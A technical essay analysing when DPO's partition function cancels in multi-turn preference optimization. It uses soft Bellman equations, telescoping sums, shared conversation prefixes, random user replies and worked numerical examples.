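# When the Normalizing Constant Cancels in Multi-Turn DPO: Shared Conversation Prefixes and Random Replies

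## How DPO removes its normalizing constant in a single exchange

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a language model on pairs of answers to the same prompt, where a person or another model has picked the better answer in each pair. It makes the chosen answer more likely relative to the rejected one. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) proposed it in *Direct Preference Optimization* as a replacement for the usual form of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, developers fit a separate reward model to the judgments, then let the language model generate answers and reinforce those that the reward model scores highly. DPO has the same mathematical objective but uses a single loss function on the pairs. When Rafailov and colleagues trained models to summarize Reddit posts, GPT-4 preferred the DPO summaries to human-written ones about 61% of the time, against 57%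 for the standard RLHF algorithm. Developers still use DPO for open models such as Olmo 3 and Nemotron 3, although Lambert, in *Lecture 6* of a course on RLHF, thinks it leads to a good model but not the best one.

DPO works because its normalizing constant, which nobody can compute for language, cancels out of the loss when both answers reply to the same prompt. Developers now also apply DPO to longer stretches of conversation, in which the model takes several turns and a user or software tool replies in between. It is much less clear what two such stretches must have in common for the constant to cancel.

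### The optimal policy and its normalizer

Write s for the prompt and a for an answer. A policy π gives each answer a probability π(a|s), and a language model is a policy in this sense. Training starts from a reference policy π_ref, usually the model as supervised fine-tuning left it, which stays frozen. If the reward r(s,a) is a number for how good the answer is, RLHF looks for the policy that maximizes

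average of r(s,a) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where the average runs over answers that π generates. The second term is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of log(π(a|s) / π_ref(a|s)) over those same answers. It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as they move apart. The positive number β sets the price of moving apart. Without such a price, the model could drift towards answers on which the reward model is unreliable, or collapse onto a single high-scoring answer.

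This problem has an exact solution. Putting both terms under one average gives

average of ( r(s,a) − β log( π(a|s) / π_ref(a|s) ) ),

and dividing by −β turns the maximization into a minimization of

average of log( π(a|s) / ( π_ref(a|s) exp(r(s,a)/β) ) ).

This would be a KL divergence if the denominator were a probability distribution. It is the reference policy with each answer reweighted according to its reward, and the reweighted numbers do not in general add up to one. Their sum is the partition function, or normalizer:

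Z(s) = Σ_a π_ref(a|s) exp(r(s,a)/β).

Dividing by it yields a proper distribution,

π∗(a|s) = π_ref(a|s) exp(r(s,a)/β) / Z(s),

and the quantity to minimize becomes KL(π ‖ π∗) − log Z(s). The normalizer depends on the prompt, the reward and the reference policy, but π has no influence on it. Only the KL term can shrink, and it reaches zero exactly when π equals π∗. So π∗ is the optimal policy. (The best attainable value of the original objective is β log Z(s), known in reinforcement learning as the soft value of s.)

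The formula is impractical to use directly because Z(s) is a sum over every possible answer. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the word fragments from which a model builds text, there are about 10^470 different answers of 100 tokens, and each would need a probability and a reward. Sampling is of limited help. Z(s) is the average of exp(r(s,a)/β) over answers from the reference policy, and at β = 0.1 an answer whose reward is higher by 1 counts about 22,000 times as much. A few rare, high-reward answers can therefore make up most of the sum, and a modest sample will usually miss them.

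### How the constant cancels

Rafailov and colleagues therefore turned the formula round. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(s,a) = β log( π∗(a|s) / π_ref(a|s) ) + β log Z(s).

The first term on the right, the log-ratio, takes little compute to evaluate for any policy, since a language model computes the probability of a given answer directly, but the second term is intractable.

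The link to human judgments is the Bradley-Terry model, an assumption about how rewards produce choices. It puts the probability that a rater prefers answer a to answer b at

exp(r(s,a)) / ( exp(r(s,a)) + exp(r(s,b)) ) = σ( r(s,a) − r(s,b) ),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)) is the logistic function. Only the difference in rewards matters. Substituting the expression for the reward, that difference is

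β log( π∗(a|s) / π_ref(a|s) ) + β log Z(s) − β log( π∗(b|s) / π_ref(b|s) ) − β log Z(s)

= β log( π∗(a|s) / π_ref(a|s) ) − β log( π∗(b|s) / π_ref(b|s) ).

The two copies of β log Z(s) are the same number with opposite signs, and they are gone. What remains contains nothing but probabilities of the two answers. DPO puts the policy in training, π_θ, in the place of π∗ and maximizes the probability of the choices that raters made. For a preferred answer a and a rejected answer b, the loss is

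−log σ( β log( π_θ(a|s) / π_ref(a|s) ) − β log( π_θ(b|s) / π_ref(b|s) ) ),

averaged over the dataset. Each gradient step pushes the log-probability of a up and that of b down, and pushes harder on pairs whose log-ratios are in the wrong order.

The subtraction comes from the Bradley-Terry model, so it is justified only to the extent that the model describes raters' preferences. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (Wills, Li and colleagues, 2026) works out which preferences the model excludes. Suppose raters prefer a to b 73% of the time, and b to c 73% of the time. Each figure corresponds to a reward gap of 1, so the gap between a and c must be 2, and raters must prefer a to c 88% of the time. If they in fact do so only 75% of the time, no assignment of rewards fits all three figures, even though the majority choices form a consistent order, with a first, b second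 and c last. A larger network does not help, because it can change only the rewards, not the formula that converts them into preference rates.

### One prompt against two

A small example shows why the shared prompt matters. Suppose β = 1 and there are two prompts, each with only two possible answers. The reference policy gives each answer a probability of 0.5. Prompt s is an easy factual question, and both answers to it are decent. Prompt s′ asks for a difficult proof, and both answers to it are poor.

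| Prompt | Answer | Reward | Optimal probability | Log-ratio | β log Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| s | a | 2 | 0.73 | 0.38 | 1.62 |
| s | b | 1 | 0.27 | −0.62 | 1.62 |
| s′ | a′ | 0 | 0.73 | 0.38 | −0.38 |
| s′ | b′ | −1 | 0.27 | −0.62 | −0.38 |

In every row, the log-ratio and β log Z add up to the reward. The log-ratios of a and b differ by 0.38 − (−0.62) = 1, which is the true difference in reward. The same holds for a′ and b′.

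Suppose raters compare b, the weaker answer to the easy question, with a′, the better answer to the hard one. The rewards are 1 and 0, so they choose b 73% of the time. But at the optimal policy the log-ratios differ by −0.62 − 0.38 = −1, so the DPO formula predicts 27%. The formula omits β log Z(s) − β log Z(s′), which equals 2 here. The loss has no term for this difference, so training can fit the raters' choices only by changing the policy, which raises the probability of b and lowers that of a′. A policy that gives b a probability of 0.73 and a′ a probability of 0.27 fits this comparison perfectly, but it ranks the worse answer first on both prompts.

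The two prompts have the same optimal policy because their rewards differ only by a constant, 2. More generally, Rafailov and colleagues prove that adding any function of the prompt alone to the reward changes neither the optimal policy nor the predicted preferences between answers to the same prompt. Same-prompt pairs therefore contain no information about how well a model can do on one prompt compared with another, and DPO does not need it. Cross-prompt pairs do contain that information, but DPO has no term to represent it.

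Some methods compare answers to different prompts, so they have to handle Z another way. *Relative Preference Optimization* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2024) assumes that similar prompts have similar normalizers, gives less weight to pairs from dissimilar prompts, and ignores the remaining difference. Its models did better than DPO in dialogue and summarization, so the approximation does not necessarily ruin performance. But similar wording is a weak guarantee of similar normalizers, because a model may be far better at "state this theorem" than at "prove this theorem".

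When the data has only one answer per prompt, such as a reply that a user marked with a thumbs-up, there is no second copy of Z to subtract. Richemond, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Offline Regularised Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models Alignment*, train a second function alongside the policy to estimate β log Z(s) for each prompt. An error in that estimate biases the policy, because the answers in the data come from a different policy than the one being trained. On models of up to 3 billion parameters, their method clearly outperformed Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), an earlier method for single answers that treats Z as constant across the prompts in a batch. DPO needs neither the second function nor KTO's assumption, because the two answers it compares share a prompt.

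### What the loss leaves undetermined

Removing Z also has a cost. Im, Danieli and colleagues (2026), in *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization*, argue that a loss whose value does not depend on Z gives a model too little information to learn calibrated likelihoods, that is, sensible absolute probabilities for its answers. In their example the reference policy gives three answers A, B and C probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, and the data consist of one judgment, that B is better than A. Take two policies that training might reach:

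- A 0.23, B 0.47, C 0.30
- A 0.10, B 0.20, C 0.70

Under both policies, B is twice as likely as A, so the DPO loss is identical. But under the second, the preferred answer is less likely than it was before training, and most of the probability has gone to C, which no rater saw. Researchers call this likelihood displacement. Lambert describes a training run on a small Olmo model in which the margin between chosen and rejected answers widened while the log-probability of the chosen answers gradually fell.

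Im and colleagues add a penalty when the combined probability of the two answers in a pair moves away from its starting value. The first policy above is not penalized because it keeps that total at 0.7, while the second is penalized for letting it fall to 0.3. In practice, they adjust the probabilities for length. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, ordinary DPO lowered the average score on seven knowledge and reasoning benchmarks by 3.25 points, while DPO with the penalty raised it by 3.04.

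The cancellation is mathematically valid. Because a language model's probabilities always sum to one, all three probabilities would be fixed if accurate comparisons also linked C to the other two answers. But preference datasets typically hold only two of the vast number of possible answers to each prompt, and the loss has no terms for the rest. This is still true when conversations branch from a common history.

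### From one exchange to a conversation

In a conversation, the prompt becomes a history. Xiong, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning*, set out the notation for models that solve mathematics problems by writing and running code. The state s is everything in the conversation up to the model's next turn, and the first state is the opening prompt. The action a is one complete turn by the model. The observation o is what comes back, here the output of the code. The next state is the old one with both appended:

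s₂ = (s₁, a₁, o₁), s₃ = (s₂, a₂, o₂), and so on.

The whole sequence of turns and observations from a starting state onward is a trajectory.

*Regressing the Relative Future* (Gao, Zhan et al., 2024) uses the same scheme for dialogue, where the observation is a user's reply. If code always prints the same output, the transition to the next state is deterministic, because the history and the model's turn fix what follows. A user might answer the same question in many ways, so the transition in dialogue is random. The action in this scheme is a whole turn, whereas *From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna et al., 2024) treats each token as an action, which makes every transition within a single answer deterministic.

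A shared prefix is a history from which a model generates two or more continuations. The state at its end is the branch point. A preferred and a rejected continuation from the same branch point form a branch pair. Gao and colleagues point out that such pairs are easy to produce with text, because feeding a partial transcript back into the model returns it to that state. *Dual-Agent Co-Training for Health Coaching via Implicit Adversarial Preference Optimization (2026)* gives a typical procedure. A simulated coach and client talk until a selected coach turn, where the coach model samples several candidate utterances from the same dialogue history. The client model then samples several responses to each, and the branching continues from there.

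*SafeBranch* (2026) compares same-state pairs with pairs from separate runs for agents that act in physical or simulated surroundings. DPO on safe and unsafe runs that shared no decision context left the agents close to the untrained baseline, and same-state pairs accounted for the improvement. This suggests that cancelling the normalizer helps, but it does not isolate that effect, because a same-state pair also directs the training signal at the one decision that made a run unsafe.

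The simplest branch pair stops one turn after the branch point. *Olmo 3* (2025) uses multi-turn preference pairs of this kind, which differ only in the last turn. The single-exchange derivation then applies unchanged, with the whole earlier conversation as the prompt, and Z(s) at the branch point cancels. If the conversation continues, the two continuations pass through different states, each with its own normalizer.

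## Why only the starting state's normalizer survives over many turns

When a preferred and a rejected continuation run for three turns each, they pass through up to five states, the shared starting state and two more on each side. If transitions are deterministic, the later states' normalizers cancel within each continuation, before the two are compared. Only the starting state's normalizer remains, and it cancels in the comparison, as it does in a single exchange.

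In *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization*, Zhang (2026) explicitly assumes that each tool output an agent receives is a deterministic function of the history. A calculator satisfies this assumption, but random user replies violate it and leave an extra term.

### Values that include later turns

Over several turns, the RLHF objective adds up rewards and penalties along the whole trajectory. The policy should maximize the average of

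Σ_t ( r(s_t,a_t) − β log( π(a_t|s_t) / π_ref(a_t|s_t) ) ).

The easiest way to solve this problem is to work backwards from the end. Nothing follows the last turn, so choosing it is a single exchange with the whole history as the prompt, and the best attainable value is the soft value V(s) = β log Z(s). One turn earlier, a turn a earns r(s,a) and leads to a known next state s′, from which the model can obtain V(s′) at best. What matters for the choice at s is therefore the total

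Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + V(s′),

which is the soft Q-value of the turn. If the conversation ends with a, V(s′) is zero. Choosing a turn at s is now a single exchange again, except that Q has taken the place of r, and the earlier solution carries over:

V(s) = β log Z(s), with Z(s) = Σ_a π_ref(a|s) exp(Q(s,a)/β),

π∗(a|s) = π_ref(a|s) exp( (Q(s,a) − V(s)) / β ).

Together with the definition of Q, these are the soft Bellman equations. Repeating the same step leads back to the opening prompt. The history only grows, so a conversation cannot return to an earlier state and the recursion never loops.

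The word "soft" refers to the way V summarizes the available turns. As β approaches zero, V(s) approaches the largest Q-value at s. As β grows, V(s) approaches the average Q-value under the reference policy. In between, it is a compromise: the model can favour good turns, but it pays for departing from the reference policy. (Rafailov and colleagues, in *From r to Q*, include β log π_ref(a|s) in Q instead of weighting the sum by π_ref. This gives the same V and the same optimal policy.)

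### How the intermediate values cancel

Write ℓ for the log-ratio of a turn under the optimal policy, β log( π∗(a|s) / π_ref(a|s) ). Taking logarithms in the formula for π∗ gives

ℓ = Q(s,a) − V(s) = r(s,a) + V(s′) − V(s).

So the log-ratio of a turn is its reward plus the change in soft value that it brings about. Solving for the reward, and writing out a conversation of three turns, gives

r(s₁,a₁) = ℓ₁ + V(s₁) − V(s₂)

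r(s₂,a₂) = ℓ₂ + V(s₂) − V(s₃)

r(s₃,a₃) = ℓ₃ + V(s₃) − 0

Now add the three lines. V(s₂) enters with a minus sign because turn one leads to s₂, and with a plus sign because turn two starts there. V(s₃) does the same one line further down. Both vanish, and what is left is

total reward = ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + ℓ₃ + V(s₁).

A sum whose inner terms cancel like this is called a telescoping sum. The argument holds for any number of turns, so the total reward of any complete trajectory equals the sum of the log-ratios plus the soft value of the starting state. Rafailov and colleagues derived this identity for single tokens. Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024), in *Exploratory Preference Optimization*, state it for any decision process with deterministic transitions, even if the starting state is random and the learner doesn't know the transition rule.

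Suppose raters compare whole trajectories and follow the Bradley-Terry model applied to total rewards. If the preferred trajectory and the rejected one both start at s₁, then V(s₁) appears in both totals and the subtraction removes it. Replacing π∗ by the policy in training gives the multi-turn loss

−log σ( sum of log-ratios on the preferred side − sum of log-ratios on the rejected side ).

Only the model's own turns contribute log-ratios to the two sums, so an implementation has to leave out the probabilities of observations, such as user text and tool output. The two trajectories may also differ in length, since each contains V(s₁) exactly once whether it ends after two turns or six.

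Rafailov and colleagues require both trajectories to start at the same state and end at a terminal state, after which there is no further reward. Both conditions follow from a more general form of the identity, in which the rewards over a stretch of conversation from state s to state s″ add up to the log-ratios plus V(s) − V(s″). Comparing two stretches leaves a difference in V(s) if they start at different states, and a difference in V(s″) if they stop mid-conversation. The shared starting state doesn't have to be the opening prompt, because the Bellman equations hold at every state.

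The cancellation also depends on the loss summing the log-ratios before making any comparison. Zhang contrasts two regression losses for fitting the same optimal policy. Fitting each step separately requires the soft value at every intermediate state, while fitting the sum over the trajectory requires it only at the starting state. A loss on pairs with a common start does not require it at all.

Developers used this loss before they had a derivation for it. Song and colleagues' Exploration-Based Trajectory Optimization (ETO, 2024) trains agents on pairs of complete interactions and sums the log-ratios over all rounds on each side. According to *SDPO* (2025), a paper on a related loss for social dialogue agents, ETO extended DPO to whole sessions "without rigorous proof". The telescoping identity provides that proof when transitions are deterministic and the interactions run to their end.

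### A two-turn example

Suppose a model is repairing a program. In turn one it either runs the failing test (A) or opens the source file (B), and each action has a fixed output. In turn two it proposes one of two repairs. After A, the repairs score 2 and 0. After B, both score 1. Turn one earns no reward. β is 1, and the reference policy chooses each option with probability 1/2 in both turns.

Working backwards, the soft values are

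V(after A) = log( 0.5 e² + 0.5 e⁰ ) = 1.434

V(after B) = log( 0.5 e¹ + 0.5 e¹ ) = 1

V(start) = log( 0.5 e^1.434 + 0.5 e¹ ) = 1.240

The reference policy would score 1 on average after either turn. But after A one repair is better than the other, and being able to favor it adds 0.434 after subtracting the penalty. So the optimal policy picks A with probability 0.607, although A and B have the same immediate reward. After A it proposes the better repair with probability 0.881, and after B it favors neither repair.

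| Turn one | Turn two | Total reward | Log-ratio, turn one | Log-ratio, turn two | Sum of log-ratios |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | repair scoring 2 | 2 | 0.194 | 0.566 | 0.760 |
| A | repair scoring 0 | 0 | 0.194 | −1.434 | −1.240 |
| B | either repair | 1 | −0.240 | 0 | −0.240 |

In every row, adding V(start) = 1.240 to the sum of log-ratios gives the total reward. The sum is 0.760 for A followed by the better repair and −0.240 for B followed by either repair, so the difference is 1, which equals the true difference in reward. Raters who follow the Bradley-Terry model prefer the path through A 73% of the time, the same probability that the loss assigns to that preference.

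Suppose a developer instead takes only the second turns and pairs the repair that scored 2 after A with a repair that scored 1 after B. The rewards still differ by 1, but the log-ratios differ by 0.566. The missing 0.434 is V(after A) − V(after B), which remains because the two repairs start from different states. At the optimal policy, the loss would predict a 64% preference, while raters show a 73% preference. Comparing answers to two different prompts causes the same kind of error.

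Cutting the trajectories short causes an error of the same size. If raters compare A with B on turn one's rewards alone, both rewards are zero, so they have no reason to prefer either. But the log-ratios differ by 0.194 − (−0.240) = 0.434, because they already include what each turn makes possible later.

The value at the start can also be computed in a single step, without any intermediate values. With deterministic transitions, the model's turns determine the whole trajectory, so a trajectory is in effect one long answer to the starting state. The reference policy gives each of the four trajectories a probability of 0.25, and the normalizer over trajectories is

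0.25 ( e² + e⁰ + e¹ + e¹ ) = 3.456,

whose logarithm is again 1.240. The optimal policy gives each trajectory its reference probability times exp(total reward / β), divided by this one number. For A followed by the better repair, that is 0.25 · 7.389 / 3.456 = 0.534, the same as 0.607 · 0.881. The intermediate normalizers appear only when one splits this probability into a choice at turn one and a choice at turn two.

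### The objection that every turn leaves its own normalizer

Shi, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Multi-Turn Preference Optimization for Language Agents*, reach the opposite conclusion. They argue that Z(s) depends on the current state, which "precludes its cancellation" in multi-turn settings as long as the penalty applies to the policy. They therefore replace that penalty with one on occupancy measures, which record how often a policy visits each state and takes each turn there.

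Their argument starts from the single-exchange formula, in which the optimal probability of a turn is π_ref(a|s) exp(r(s,a)/β) / Z(s). If one applies this formula at every turn, each reward equals its own log-ratio plus β log Z(s), and a trajectory's total reward is

sum of log-ratios + β log Z(s₁) + β log Z(s₂) + β log Z(s₃) + …

All the normalizers now have plus signs. Those at s₂ and s₃ differ between the two trajectories, so subtracting one total from the other does not remove them, and Shi and colleagues are right on this premise.

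But the formula solves a different problem from the one they set. It describes a policy that maximizes each turn's reward without regard to later turns, whereas their derivation starts from an objective that sums rewards over the whole trajectory. In the repair example, such a policy chooses A and B with equal probability because neither earns an immediate reward. It attains 0.5 · 1.434 + 0.5 · 1 = 1.217 on the penalized objective, less than the optimal policy's 1.240. When Q replaces r in the formula, the normalizer still depends on the state, but the next state's value enters through Q with the opposite sign and cancels that state's normalizer.

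A formula that Xie and colleagues use for imperfect policies makes the relation between the two readings exact. Take any function f(s,a) in place of the true Q, build a policy from it in the same way, and write V_f for the resulting soft values. Then for every complete trajectory

sum of log-ratios = total reward − V_f(s₁) + Σ_t ( f(s_t,a_t) − r(s_t,a_t) − V_f(s_{t+1}) ).

Each term in the last sum is a Bellman error, which is f minus the sum of the reward and the next state's value. For the true Q, every Bellman error is zero, and the telescoping identity returns. If f is just the immediate reward, each error is −V_f(s_{t+1}), which is minus β log Z at the next state. So the normalizers that Shi and colleagues could not cancel are the Bellman errors of a policy based only on immediate reward. DPO training tends to correct this fault in the policy. In the example, the policy that splits evenly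 between A and B implies a 64% chance that raters will prefer the better path through A to the one through B. Raters prefer it 73% of the time, and making A more likely lowers the loss. With accurate comparisons among all four trajectories, the loss is lowest at the optimal policy, where A has a probability of 0.607.

Shi and colleagues also discount later rewards by a factor γ below one, but the objection still fails. If the discount applies only to the rewards, as they write it, the discounted rewards can replace the original ones in the identity. If it also applies to the penalty, the Q-value becomes r(s,a) + γV(s′). Multiplying the log-ratio of turn t by γ^(t−1) then makes the sum telescope as before, leaving only V(s₁). Transitions are deterministic in their description of the task, which defines the next state as a function of the current state and the action. This does not count against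 the loss they propose, which must be judged on its own derivation and results, but it removes the reason they give for needing that loss when transitions are deterministic.

The objection is sound for a different class of methods. Zhang analyses an update that scores each token by its ordinary advantage, which is the expected final reward after the token minus the expected final reward before it, with an older version of the model generating the rest in both cases. Multiplying the resulting token probabilities gives the trajectory-level optimum only if the local normalizers accumulate to the same total on every path, and in the repair example they do not. If the older model is the reference policy, A and B both have an advantage of zero, and the two repairs after A have advantages of +1 and −1. The path through A accumulates log( 0.5 e + 0.5 e⁻¹ ) = 0.434, and the path through B accumulates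 zero. The ordinary advantage reflects how the old model would continue and leaves out how much better the improved one could do. Normalizers therefore accumulate whenever a method fits something other than the optimal soft value at each step.

### What the log-ratio of one turn measures

DPO's log-ratios are often called implicit rewards. The name is accurate for a whole trajectory, up to the constant V(s₁), but it can mislead for a single turn. In the example, A has a reward of 0 but a log-ratio of 0.194. The log-ratio is the turn's optimal advantage, Q(s,a) − V(s), so it includes the value of an opportunity that yields reward only at turn two.

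Comparisons between complete conversations cannot determine the reward for each turn. Suppose running the failing test earned 1, and both repairs after it earned 1 less than before. Every conversation's total reward would stay the same, as would the raters' choices and the optimal policy. More generally, we can take any function Φ of the state that is zero at the end of the conversation and add Φ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each turn from state s to state s′. Ng and colleagues showed in 1999 that this preserves the optimal policy. Rafailov and colleagues prove that it also preserves preferences between trajectories with the same start, because the added terms telescope too.

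They also checked whether a trained model's log-ratios assigned credit sensibly. They applied DPO to Pythia 2.8B, a small open model, using comparisons of Reddit summaries in which raters judged only the whole summary. In a correct summary of a post about a $38,000 offer for an entry-level job, they changed the offer to $250,000 and the job to a management position. The log-ratios stood out at the false words, including the second error after the first had already occurred, and stayed much the same elsewhere. This is encouraging, but it is a qualitative result from a handful of summaries and does not show that DPO can find the one bad turn in a long conversation.

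Rafailov and colleagues ran a second experiment that relies more directly on the telescoping sum. If log-ratios include future value, then searching for the most probable text under a DPO-trained model should amount to searching for text with a high long-run reward. They used beam search, which extends several candidate texts in parallel and keeps the most probable ones. Keeping five candidates instead of one improved the win rate against human-preferred summaries by 10–15%. With more than five, the summaries became far longer and the win rate fell, which they attribute to over-optimizing an imperfect reward. Beam search can also help models trained without DPO, so I would not put much weight on the gain as evidence for the identity.

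### A guarantee for DPO with deterministic transitions

The identity describes the optimal policy, but DPO has to find a policy from a finite number of comparisons. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, prove a bound on how far short it can fall. Their main question is whether learning from final outcomes needs much more data than learning from feedback on every step, and the result for DPO is an extension of their answer. It rests on these assumptions:

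- Transitions are deterministic, and every trajectory starts from the same fixed state.
- The reference policy generates both trajectories in each pair, and raters follow the Bradley-Terry model applied to total rewards, which lie between 0 and some maximum R.
- The set Π of policies that training can produce contains the optimal policy π∗.
- For every policy in Π and every trajectory, the sum of the log-ratios lies between −R and R.

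DPO here means choosing the policy in Π with the lowest loss on n pairs. With probability at least 1 − δ, that policy's shortfall on the KL-penalized objective is at most a constant times

H^(3/2) · R · e^(2R) · √( C · log(|Π|/δ) / n ).

H is the number of steps in a trajectory, and |Π| is the number of policies in the set Π. The coverage coefficient C is the largest ratio of how often any policy in Π reaches a given state and takes a given action there to how often the reference policy does so.

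The telescoping identity allows the third assumption to be this weak. Xie and colleagues observe that a set of policies containing π∗ also contains an exact model of the rewards, up to the constant at the starting state, so no separate assumption about a reward model or a value function is necessary. The constant does not matter because all trajectories in the theorem share a starting state.

The bound's scaling is more useful than its absolute size. Quadrupling the number of pairs halves the bound. If C stays the same, doubling the number of steps requires eight times as many pairs for the same guarantee. The factor R · e^(2R) rises from about 7 when R = 1 to about 110,000 when R = 5. Jia and colleagues regard this exponential growth as inherent in the Bradley-Terry model. Raters choose the better trajectory 99.3% of the time when it is better by 5 and 99.8% of the time when it is better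 by 6, so it takes many comparisons to tell the two gaps apart.

Their theorem improves on earlier work because C is a ratio for a single state and action, while most previous bounds used a ratio for whole trajectories, which can grow exponentially with length. If a policy is twice as likely as the reference to take the right action at each of ten steps, it is 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times as likely to produce the entire sequence. Where the available states do not depend on earlier actions, the ratio for any single state and action is only 2. Xie and colleagues had expected DPO-based methods to need coverage of whole trajectories, but the theorem shows that learning from a fixed dataset is possible without it.

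This is hard to prove because raters judge only totals. A learned policy might assign too much value to an early step and too little to a later one, by the same amount, so that the errors cancel on the trajectories in the data and reappear when a new policy combines the steps differently. But if the reference policy often passes through a given state, arriving and leaving by many routes, it will produce many of those combinations itself. Errors that cancel along one route will then fail to cancel along another and will show up in the data. In a lemma based on this observation, Jia and colleagues show that moving from the reference policy to another policy increases the average squared error of the totals by a factor of at most about H³ · C.

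The improvement disappears for conversations because the state contains the full history. Only one route leads to each state, so the last state and turn identify the whole trajectory. Jia and colleagues acknowledge this for language models, where C is essentially the trajectory ratio again. In the repair example, the optimal policy takes the path through A to the better repair with probability 0.534, against 0.25 under the reference policy. The ratio of these probabilities, 2.14, is the largest for any state and turn and also the largest for any trajectory. The stronger version of the theorem applies to settings such as robotics, where different sequences of movements can end in the same position.

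Poor coverage can make DPO fail even when the normalizer cancels exactly. Xie and colleagues construct a single-turn problem with two possible answers, in which the reference policy almost never gives the better one. Both answers reply to the same prompt, so the normalizer cancels, but the better answer appears too rarely to be compared with the other. They analyze online DPO, which generates a new pair from the current policy in every round. For small β, there is a substantial chance that every policy it produces remains clearly worse than the best policy for ½ · exp(1/(8β)) rounds. At β = 0.01, that is about 134,000 rounds.

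## What a shared prefix does and does not guarantee

The telescoping identity holds from any state, so it can start at a branch point s_k. If two continuations run from s_k to their ends with deterministic transitions, V(s_k) cancels just as V(s₁) does for whole conversations.

Including the shared prefix when computing the loss over both conversations does not change the loss. A model assigns the same turn the same probability after the same history, so each prefix turn adds the same log-ratio to both sums. This holds for any model parameters, so the prefix turns cancel in the gradient as well as the loss. The starting value is now V(s₁) instead of V(s_k), and it cancels too.

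*Marco-o1 v2* (2025), which trains reasoning models on DPO pairs from tree-structured data, masks the shared tokens to keep them out of the gradient. With the standard loss, these tokens contribute nothing to the gradient even without the mask. The mask matters if the developer has changed the loss, for example by dividing each side's sum by its length or by adding a term that rewards a high probability for the preferred text.

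The cancellation is guaranteed only up to the first difference. In *TAB-PO*, Fodeh, Ma and colleagues (2026) study pairs of structured records that are nearly identical except for a few labels. A bracket or field name may appear in both records after the first differing label, but it follows different text in each, so its log-ratios need not cancel. Fodeh and colleagues argue that ordinary DPO can direct its gradient toward such formatting instead of toward the labels that determine whether a record is correct.

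It also follows that the model cannot learn how good the prefix was from a branch pair. *BranPO* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) trains search agents with reinforcement learning on branched continuations and scores each prefix separately. It averages the outcomes of the prefix's continuations and compares that average with those for other attempts at the same question. For the continuations, its update points in nearly the same direction as DPO's gradient, as long as the model is close to indifferent between the two continuations.

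If replies are random, the identity gains one extra term for each observation. Xiong and colleagues derive it in this form:

total reward = sum of log-ratios + V(s₁) + sum of value innovations.

A value innovation is V of the state that actually followed, minus the average V over the states that could have followed. It is positive when the user's reply leads to a state with a higher V than expected. Replies inside a shared prefix are the same in both conversations, so their innovations cancel as well. Suppose two conversations have six turns and five user replies each. If they share only the opening prompt, ten innovations remain in the comparison. If they branch after the third reply, four remain, and if they differ only in the last turn, none do. A later branch leaves fewer uncancelled terms, but one late reply with a large innovation can outweigh several early replies with small ones.

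### When the opening prompt is enough

Two complete conversations from the same opening prompt share a starting state, so their normalizer cancels without any branching. *Playpen* (Horst, Mazzaccara and colleagues, 2025) trains a small Llama model on dialogue games such as Taboo and Wordle, using one dataset of 10,123 pairs of whole dialogues from the same game and another of 87,626 pairs that share their history up to a branching point. The starting state's normalizer cancels in both. Branching here adds more pairs, each of which points to a particular decision.

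Branching is necessary if the openings differ. *PB-GRPO* (2026), a reinforcement learning method for socially adaptive agents, generates new opening messages for its simulated users in every epoch. If a developer paired conversations from different epochs for DPO, the two would have different starting values, even if the user wanted the same thing in both. Two continuations from the same point in one of those conversations would share a starting value.

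It is also necessary if the developer drops the early turns from the loss, because the rest of each conversation then starts from its own state, so sharing an opening prompt no longer helps.

Engineers also use "prefix sharing" to mean a way to save computation. In *Accelerating Direct Preference Optimization with Prefix Sharing*, Wang and Hegde process the preferred and rejected answers as one sequence, so that the model reads their common prompt only once. A mask keeps the answers from influencing each other. This raises training throughput by a factor of 1.1 to 1.5 and does not affect convergence, as expected, since the loss is the same. The technique cannot create a shared state where the data lacks one.

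*TMPO* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) makes the cancellation argument for image generators, which turn noise into a picture over many steps. It splits each run into 27 branches and divides each branch's probability by the group's total. The normalizer cancels because all the branches share it. Separate runs from the same starting point would share it too, so the branching mainly saves computation and spreads out the exploration.

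### The same function of the same input

V takes the history as its input. The function depends on the reference policy, β, the reward, how users and tools respond, and the number of turns left. V is guaranteed to cancel only if both the input and the function are the same on the two sides.

It is easy to check whether two continuations started from the same messages. *Context Branching for LLM Conversations* (2025) describes software that stores a conversation as an ordered list of messages, including system messages, and identifies each checkpoint by a hash of that list. Two continuations from one checkpoint have the same visible history. However, conversations with the same text can have different hashes, since the hash may cover timestamps that the model never reads. The hash also does not cover files, databases or anything else outside the conversation, so these can differ even when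 the hashes match.

**A paraphrased prefix** is a different input, so its V may differ from the original's, though the two may be close. Suppose that only the last turn remains, that raters would score any given answer the same under both wordings, and that the rewording changes the reference probability of each answer by at most a factor of c. Then the two normalizers also differ by at most a factor of c, and the soft values differ by at most β log c. For example, suppose β is 0.1, a correct answer has reward 1, and any other answer has reward 0. If the reference policy answers correctly 2% of the time under one wording and 1% under the other, the soft values are 0.609 and 0.540. The difference of 0.069 does not cancel, but it is small compared with the reward gap of 1. It could be much larger if one wording left out a hint needed to answer correctly.

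**A summarized prefix** gives both continuations the same input if they start from the same summary and the loss computes their probabilities given that summary. V is then the value of continuing from the summary. If one continuation starts from the full transcript and the other from a summary of it, the inputs differ. Baisero and Amato (2021), in *Unbiased Asymmetric Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability*, recall the standard result that an agent can act optimally by keeping only the belief, which is the probability of each possible hidden state given the history. A summary that preserves the belief therefore does not lower the attainable reward. But V also includes the penalty for departing from the reference policy, and that policy may respond differently to a summary than to a transcript even when both contain the same facts.

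Long-running agents may also shorten their context partway through a continuation. *SPROUT* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which presents a system that branches coding agents, represents this with an update step after each turn. The step produces the next context from the old context, the model's turn and the tool output. A fixed update rule adds no randomness, but if a language model writes the summary by sampling, the transition is random even when every tool output is deterministic.

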